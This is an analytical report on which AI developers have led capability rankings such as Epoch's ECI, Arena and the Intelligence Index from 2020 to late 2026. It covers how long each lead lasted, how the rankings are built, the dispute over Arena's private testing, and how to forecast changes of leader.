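# How long AI developers have stayed at the frontier, and who predicted the changes of leader

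## What it means for an AI developer to be ahead

A large language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building the most capable models costs so much that only a handful of companies do it. Several of them have led at some point since 2020, yet people who write plans for AI safety and AI policy often assume that the current leader will stay ahead. Testing that assumption requires a definition of being ahead, and in late 2026 the definition varied from one ranking to another.

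On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for text on Arena, a public site where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives Carbon 1,539 points, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon just behind. Those scores are not adjusted for the style of the answers. The same three models lead Arena's default ranking of 22 November, which is based on 9.2 million votes over 427 models (Arena, 2026). Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, is eighth in that ranking.

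Yet Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from nine tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Carbon third, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two weeks earlier, in the first week of November, Google had led both rankings, as Souissi (2026) reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* for the French magazine Le Monde Informatique.

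Which developer is ahead also depends on the ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks run by the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers eleven fields, from chip design to law. Arena's own rankings have different leaders. Gemini 4 models took the top three places on its text ranking, but Claude Fable 5.2 was first on its ranking for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), as 杨 reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

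| Ranking | Date (2026) | First | Second | Place of Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text (default view) | 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1,527 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1,520 | 1st |
| Arena, agents | reported 25 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1,453 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 4th |
| Intelligence Index | 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 3rd, 60 |
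| GDPx | 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 19.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 16.4% | 5th, 10.9% |

Some of these margins are thin. The Chinese technology site IT之家 calls Carbon and Argon close, with seven points between them, and its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) counts any difference within the margin of error as a tie. First place also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a given job. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch then tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

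### The developers

This report is mainly about five American companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. One of them, Muse Wonder, was fourth on Arena's text ranking in late November. xAI, which Elon Musk started, makes Grok.

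The other four are Chinese. DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, names its models after itself. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and Z.ai, also from Beijing and formerly called Zhipu, makes GLM. In the week that Google took the first three places on Arena's text ranking, IT之家 reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was in 22nd place, the highest of any Chinese model.

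All four Chinese companies publish open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to them. In September 2026 the five strongest open-weight models on the Intelligence Index all came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, by the count of Artificial Analysis. They trailed the best private models by a clear distance. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the top model in the open-weight group, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. (Moonshot had not yet put the parameters online; it did so in early November.)

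### Scores, base rates and markets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. The Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general group of questions on facts and reasoning, so a model can come first overall without being the best at everything. When Carbon took first place on 28 October, it had the top score on four of the index's nine benchmarks but did not lead in coding or knowledge work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

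The ECI draws on more than 50 benchmarks and also has separate scores for each subject, and the leader can differ by subject. Before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI's model was ahead overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's.

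The frontier is the highest capability any AI model has reached on a stated measure by a given date. A lead is how far a developer is ahead of every rival on that measure, and it has a size (in points or months) and a duration. A gap is the number of months since the frontier first reached a rival's current level.

Time at the top can be measured for a model or for its developer, and the two can easily differ. According to 杨, Gemini 4 Argon took first place on Arena's text ranking at the start of October, and Carbon, also from Google, replaced it on 29 October. Argon led for about four weeks, while Google's lead continued without a break.

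To predict how long a lead will last, forecasters can start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and then consider what is special about the present one. For example, to estimate the chance that the leader will change by next summer, they might first count how often it changed over earlier periods of the same length.

Other people's forecasts are a second source. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and Manifold collect probability estimates from their users and later score them against what happened, with no real money at stake. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. A contract there might pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 97 cents implies a probability of about 97%.

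Polymarket traders bet on which company will have the top model, while Kalshi traders bet on a single named model, so a trader who backs Carbon on Kalshi loses if another Gemini model overtakes it. In October, Google won on Polymarket while every model listed on Kalshi lost, according to DeFi Rate. For December, both exchanges settle by Arena's text ranking on the 31st, checked two hours apart. On 24 November, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the top model at the end of the month, and Anthropic 1.45%.

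### Four claims that sound alike

People who call a company "ahead" may mean that it has the best released model, has the best model, released or not, has the most computing power or revenue, or is likely to stay first. Each of these can be true of a different company at the same time, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Released models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them, but some are released only to a limited group. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that when Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, Google had opened it only to selected users, with priority for defenders against cyberattacks. Most businesses choosing a model that week therefore could not have used the top-ranked one.

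Unreleased models are much harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as its Claude Mythos 5 but adds guardrails for public use. Some requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to an older and weaker model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 still came first in the index, nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public, as the article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* from the education company DeepLearning.AI points out, so independent testers could not establish how much stronger it was.

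The same safety filters make released models harder to compare. Kan and colleagues think the filters lower the overall GDPx scores of both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. So they published a second table that gives partial credit for unfinished answers and leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend), where the filters sometimes step in. They think either table is defensible. Refusals should count against a model if the question is what a customer can get done, but probably not if the question is how capable the underlying model is. OpenAI came first in both tables, but the two may not agree next time.

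Computing power and revenue measure a developer's resources. A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments or serve more customers, but it has to choose among these, so the company with the most chips may not have the best model in any given month. Revenue pays for the chips, but it also depends on price and on who already has the customers. On the day Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first for capability, it found that OpenAI made most of the models that no rival beat on both score and cost per task. Comparisons of computing power often describe countries instead of companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those shares are relevant to whether a Chinese company could overtake the American ones, but they reveal very little about whether OpenAI is ahead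 of Google.

The claim that a company will stay first is a forecast, and a ranking cannot settle it. In late September Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in Arena's text ranking, and Google's Argon passed it four days later. Specialists also get such forecasts wrong. Earlier in 2026 SemiAnalysis predicted the demise of Google's Gemini, and by November Kan and colleagues wrote "Clearly we were wrong", though they still placed Google well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on most of the tasks they test. A usable forecast has to specify the measure, the target date, and whether it concerns a model or a developer. Polymarket's 97.25% forecast for Google specified all three, but it covered less than a week and is of very little use in planning for 2028.

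### Who needs the answer

People who plan safety measures probably most need a clear definition of being ahead. Some of their plans rely on the leading developer having enough time to slow down and test its systems before a rival catches up. For them, the relevant lead is the number of months between the best model in existence, released or not, and the next company's best model. A narrow lead on a public ranking does not help them much if it lasts weeks and the plan needs a year.

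If regulators write a rule for the one leading company and the leader changes while they are writing it, the rule will apply to the wrong company. The number of developers near the frontier, and how soon others could join them, may therefore matter more to regulators than who is first today.

Investors want to know whether a developer stays in first place long enough to earn back what it spent getting there. They follow the rankings, and MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), part of a weekly note from the Japanese bank, reprints Arena's table for April, when two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were on top. Seven months later, the higher-ranked of the two was seventh.

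All three groups start by choosing a measure that fits their decision and keeping to it, because switching measures partway through can make a change of leader appear or disappear. They can then record which developer led at each date since 2020 and how many months behind the others were.

The dates on which first place passed from one developer to another give the rate of change of leader, which is the chance per month that a rival replaces the developer in first place. This is the base rate for forecasting who will be first later. Published forecasts from platforms, markets, company leaders, analysts and investors need to be scored against what happened and compared with the no-change forecast, which predicts that whoever is first when the forecast is made will still be first on the target date. Forecasters add information only if they are more accurate than the no-change forecast.

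Past rates of losing the lead apply to the future only if the same causes are still at work, so anyone using them also needs to know why earlier leads closed. They can then compare a particular plan with the record. If the plan requires one developer to stay six months ahead for three years, they can check how often any developer has done that, by the measure of being ahead that the plan depends on.

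## Choosing a measure of who is ahead

The ECI, Arena and the Intelligence Index draw on different evidence, and each can produce a leader who isn't really ahead.

### How Epoch builds the ECI

Within a few years, sometimes months, the best models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, so it no longer separates them. Older models, meanwhile, would score close to zero on its replacement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many such tests into one scale, using a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

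It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, controls how quickly the score climbs as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply near 145 but barely at all far above or below it.

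Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores, so nobody decides in advance which benchmarks are hard. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information, so a model now qualifies only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. A score of 161 means only that a model is above GPT-5 by a little over half the distance between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

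Points can also be converted into time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals roughly 26 days of progress (calculated here as 365 ÷ 14).

On 4 November 2026 Epoch announced that it had moved the index to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each score. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. Epoch publishes the average of the range and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because they define the scale.

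The index favours models that do well on many hard benchmarks, so a model that excels in only one area can get a low score. Its biggest simplification is the use of a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit can't fully capture what a model can do. They found exceptions in their own check. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Lee found another exception when comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's model led 166 to 164 overall, but not in software engineering.

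Some of the scores used in the ECI come from the developers, who can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI counters this with its own tests and with results from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models towards popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far those models trail the private ones.

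### The tie of June 2026

In mid-June 2026 Epoch announced that Claude Fable 5 had set a new record on its index. The news site ProPakistani reported that, among 198 models, it scored 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and that Anthropic had not led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two later tables show that this lead was fragile.

| Epoch's figures | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | In front |
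|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, June 2026 | 161 | 160 | Anthropic |
| First later table | 161.00 (158.16–169.22) | 161.29 (158.43–170.30) | OpenAI |
| Second later table | 162.48 (159.33–165.76) | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) | Anthropic |

This can happen without either model changing, because Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so a new model or benchmark can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. Bogaart and colleagues reported in early July that Epoch had just added seven benchmarks to the index, which may have moved GPT-5.5 Pro in front.

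In the first of the later tables, from Epoch AI, the ranges for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap from 158.43 to 169.22, which is 98% of Fable 5's range and 91% of GPT-5.5 Pro's (calculated here from the table). The difference of 0.29 points corresponds to about eight days of progress. The ranges in the second table are narrower, perhaps partly because it gives the anchors no range, whereas GPT-5 had one in the first, but the overlap is still large. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, are also within 1.5 points of Fable 5 in the second table.

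The ranges in the second table extend about three points to either side of the score, or about eleven weeks of progress, so the ECI can't reliably order two models when one is only a few weeks ahead. Overlapping ranges don't quite prove a tie, though. If two models took the same benchmark and Epoch misjudged its difficulty, both scores move in the same direction and the order may stay the same. The better test is how often one model scores higher than the other across all the plausible fits. Epoch's other reason for adopting the Bayesian method is that it allows direct comparison of models. Anthropic and OpenAI are best described as level in June 2026.

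### How Arena turns votes into points

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, also common in sports rankings, which estimates each model's strength from which models beat which. Ranking by the share of votes won would overrate models that met weak opponents. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method predicts that A would usually beat C, even if the two never met.

The ranking tool evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance* sets out the usual scale for such ratings, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The chance that a model rated A beats a model rated B is

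1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B) / 400))

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points. Against a rival with 1,528, it would win about 51.6% of the votes between the two, leaving ties aside (1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)) ≈ 0.516). Users would hardly notice such a difference, and it would take about 3,800 direct votes to distinguish it from an even split with the usual 95% confidence (calculated here). Arena collects votes on that scale, partly because it shows the best and the newest models more often than the rest, as LMArena (the company's earlier name) explained in 2025.

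An Arena vote depends on whether the answer was right, if the voter can tell, but also on its length and layout. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. His favourite model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 20th on Arena but first for the month on OpenRouter, a service that sells companies access to many models and ranks them by how much text customers process with them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested that ranking as an alternative to Arena, since paying customers have a reason to choose well. Willison cautioned that one very large customer could distort it by switching models.

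### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) made the most serious criticism of Arena. It examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Arena let developers test unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they chose. The paper counts 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total rises to 43 if Arena's separate image ranking is included.

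The objection is that a developer that tests many versions and publishes the best one will, on average, publish a score that is too high. Each score rests on a limited number of votes and so contains some luck, and picking the highest score favors lucky versions. The size of this effect is less clear. The paper simulates it but describes the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

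The researchers also tried this on the real Arena by entering the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The second complaint is that developers get unequal amounts of data from Arena. Every vote comes with a prompt that a developer can learn from. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of votes on its busiest day, but the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares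 of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, and they acknowledge that their own experience there prompted the study.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. LMArena says its rules for pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test models under them. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI. It objects that the 100-point figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that the two copies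 of the small model had overlapping error ranges, as one would expect from identical models, and that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI model as the judge.

Some of these replies are good. Overlapping scores for identical models don't show that anything is wrong, and even the two different versions' ranges overlap slightly. The disagreement over open models is partly about how to label them. LMArena says they received 40.9% of votes, while the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

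But 11 points is also the lead in the worked example above, so an advantage that is small by Arena's standards can still decide who is first. New votes remove the luck, and LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after the release. But new votes can't remove the other advantage of testing many versions, which is finding the one whose style voters like best. LMArena regards this as a service because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it is one depends on how closely voters' taste follows capability, which Arena's votes don't measure. Willison asked for a footnote on every top-ranked model giving the number of versions its developer had tried and their scores.

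Arena and the ECI can differ widely, as they did for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Willison recounts that the version that had done so well on Arena was not the one Meta released to the public, and that Arena published what he calls a "pseudo-apology" for letting this happen. In Epoch AI's table, the released Maverick has 133.03 points on the ECI, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out six days earlier, has 144.63. Arena's results that week therefore made Meta look much closer to the frontier than it was.

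### How a new version of the Intelligence Index can reorder models

The weakness of the Intelligence Index is that Artificial Analysis has to replace tests as they become too easy, and replacing them can change which developer ranks first.

Suppose an index averages four tests. Model A scores 70, 60, 50 and 40, an average of 55. Model B scores 60, 60, 50 and 46, an average of 54. The first test has become too easy, so the company swaps it for a harder one, on which A scores 30 and B scores 38. A's average falls to 45 and B's to 48.5. B is now first, though neither model has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

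Index scores are comparable only within one version of the index. On 9 June 2026, when the index had ten tests, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model at 62 and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 66, the highest score so far. A later comparison by the software company Improvado lists Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as tied at 53. The version launched on 27 October began with a top score of 58. A single chart of the top scores would seem to show the best AI model getting eight points worse in eight weeks. Artificial Analysis rescores older models, so it is safest to take every score from the same list on the same day.

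The index also measures products as customers receive them, which isn't always the same as measuring a single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, for example, Fable 5's safety filters sent 9% of the questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score combines answers from both models.

### What time horizons add

The three scales lack a natural unit, a point that the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes about each kind of score. A rating like Arena's can be read as a chance of winning, but winning twice as often doesn't mean being twice as capable. As with IQ, the size of a point on the ECI depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

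METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in time, a unit people already understand. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human. Ho and colleagues compared these horizons with their own capability scores and found a close match, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, a one-point lead means tasks about 15% longer (calculated here as two to the power of one fifth). This makes it easier to judge whether a lead matters, but it doesn't help much in deciding who is first when two developers are close.

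### Models that public rankings leave out

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in a programme named Project Glasswing were already using it before any public release. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models lists GPT-5.4 Pro in March, GPT-5.5 Pro in April and then Fable 5 in June, which puts OpenAI in the lead throughout the spring. The table doesn't include Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether Anthropic was ahead.

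Some indirect evidence suggests that the model was strong. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other capable models were available by then, including Fable 5, so the count can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone, and finding flaws is only one skill.

Anthropic ran its own version of the ECI in the safety evaluation of Mythos Preview, combining internal and external benchmarks, according to online notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Scores from that version can't go directly into Epoch's table. Ho and colleagues warn that scores from separate fits are hard to compare, and fits on different benchmarks have different scales until someone anchors them in the same way. Epoch's table also lists AI co-mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind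 system, without a score.

Export restrictions change who may use a model but not its score. In June 2026, US restrictions hit Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The newsletter Smol AI described an "export-control crisis" that dominated AI news, in the same issue that reported Fable 5's record on the ECI. Epoch's table records how people can get each model and lists Fable 5 as available through Anthropic's programming interface, but it doesn't show which customers may buy that access. As with the limited release of Gemini 4 Carbon, a company may be unable to use the top-ranked model, though this doesn't matter to a government asking which developer has the most capable system.

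### Matching the measure to the question

The measure should test what the decision depends on, even if another one is better known. Kan and colleagues, for example, built GDPx to track frontier models where they expect the models to matter most, so they left out government and real estate and included AI research.

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Whose released model is the most capable overall? | ECI | Treat a lead of under three points as a possible tie |
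| Whose answers do people prefer? | Arena | Convert the lead into a share of votes, and check that the public can get the same version |
| Which model should a company buy now? | Intelligence Index, including its separate parts | Compare scores only within one version |
| Who is best in one field? | The ECI's subject scores, or GDPx | A developer can lead overall and trail here |
| How long a task can a model finish? | METR's time horizons | Not precise enough to separate close rivals |
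| Who has the most capable model, released or not? | No public ranking | Look for developers' disclosures and for testers with early access |

A report has to choose its measure, and the smallest lead it will count, before looking at who is first. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the ranking that agrees with what one already believed. Coverage also matters for a record over several years. Epoch's trend table starts in February 2023 and Arena's first leaderboard dates from May 2023, so the record for 2020 to 2022 has to rest on single benchmarks and on which models existed at all.

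## Who led, and for how long, from 2020 to 2026

### 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as comparable earlier models, and within weeks outside developers could apply to use it through a programming interface. Over the next two years, the models that scored higher came mostly from Google and from DeepMind, which was then a separate laboratory under the same parent company, Alphabet. Neither let the public use its best models. One of the few tests run on all of these models is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3 got 44% of the questions right, DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021) 60%, its Chinchilla (March 2022) 68% and Google's PaLM (April 2022) 69%. So from late 2021 the most capable publicly described models probably belonged to Alphabet, while customers who wanted a large model mostly went to OpenAI.

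OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, which made it the best-known AI company. But OpenAI later reported that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, scored about 70% on MMLU, which is level with PaLM. Scores from these years are sparse. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any of these models led for an extended period, based on provisional ECI scores that it considers very uncertain. The eighteen months between the publication of GPT-3 and Gopher are weak evidence of a long lead, because other companies described large models in between and nobody ran them all on the same tests.

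### How long each model led after GPT-4

The ECI provides a continuous record from 2023. In early July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues announced a study in which Epoch AI took every model that scored above all earlier ones on its release and counted the days until the next such release. The first, GPT-4, led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The 17 leading models after GPT-4 stayed first for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for its o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

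Epoch AI published the length in days of the six longest leads. The table below adds the other leads, calculated for this report by the same method from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The calculation reproduces all six published figures.

| First day at the top | Model | Developer | ECI | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 352 |
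| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 98 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 |
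| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 |
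| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | about 84 |
| about 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 | about 3 |
| by 4 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166 | at most 66 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | 26 by 5 December |

No other company's model came close to GPT-4 in 2023. The best, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored 121.1, five points lower. But GPT-4's 352 days at the top are partly due to noise. OpenAI's first version of GPT-4 Turbo, dated 25 January 2024 in Epoch's data, scored 125.98 against GPT-4's 126.19. If it had scored a quarter of a point higher, GPT-4's time at the top would have ended after 317 days.

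During the spring and summer of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic took first place from each other every few months. In September OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, and in December o1 beat o1-mini by another 6.0. No other new leader up to June 2026 improved on the old one by more than 3.2 points. Google has led twice, for about three weeks each time. OpenAI then replaced its own best model three times between February and April 2026. In June Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, but the two were effectively tied.

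Fable 5 then led all summer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and pointed to benchmarks on which Sol outperformed Fable 5, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. On the ECI, however, Sol scored just below Fable 5, as did Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 later that month.

The rest of the record depends on scattered reports. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its test of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and did not list GPT-6 Astra among the leading models. By 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Astra, so OpenAI must have released it within those three days. The two models' ECI scores in the table come from Lee. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small news site, gives 9 November as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2. Astra therefore led for at most 66 days. Google released its Gemini 4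 models during that time, and if one of them scored above 166, Google led for part of the autumn.

### How firm the dates are

Epoch acknowledges that it counted any increase in the score as a change at the top, even where the difference was well within the margin of error. It expects a stricter rule would lengthen several leads "moderately". The scores also change whenever Epoch refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, 153.43 in the July study and 153.06 in the September data. The record ranks old models by the latest estimates, so someone reading the index at the time may have seen a different leader.

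The length of a lead can change by weeks depending on which release date is used. Epoch dates o1 to 17 December 2024, when developers got access through the API, but OpenAI had released it on 5 December. Counting from the earlier date, o1 led for 110 days, not 98, and Epoch's observation that no model since GPT-4 has reached 100 days would be wrong. Epoch's files also give two release dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 98 days for o1 imply 25 March 2025, the date used in the table above, but the September data have 31 March.

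The dates for o3 matter more. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch uses the release date. If a company's lead starts when it announces a model, Google didn't lead at all in the spring of 2025, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger one. The release date is safer for comparing products, since the o3 that OpenAI released may not have been the one it announced, but it's probably the wrong date for judging which company has the most capable model, including unreleased ones.

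When two models come out on the same day, the table gives first place to the one with the higher score and no days to the other. On 12 September 2024 the two models were o1-mini and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, so the rule didn't affect which developer led. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They scored 155.85 and 155.55 respectively in the July study, and 156.22 and 154.98 in the September data. If Claude Opus 4.6 had scored higher in the July study, Anthropic would have led for 28 days, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out.

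(The September data contain 16 leaders after GPT-4 up to GPT-5.5 Pro, one fewer than Epoch counted in July. Epoch may have included GPT-4 itself or a same-day release, or the refit may have removed a model.)

### The same record by developer

A plan that relies on the leading company is unaffected when that company's new model overtakes its old one, so the next table merges consecutive leading models from the same developer into one run (calculated here from the table above).

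| Developer | Run | Models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | to 9 April 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | to 20 June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | to 12 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | to 25 March 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | to 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | to 18 November 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
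| Google | to 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
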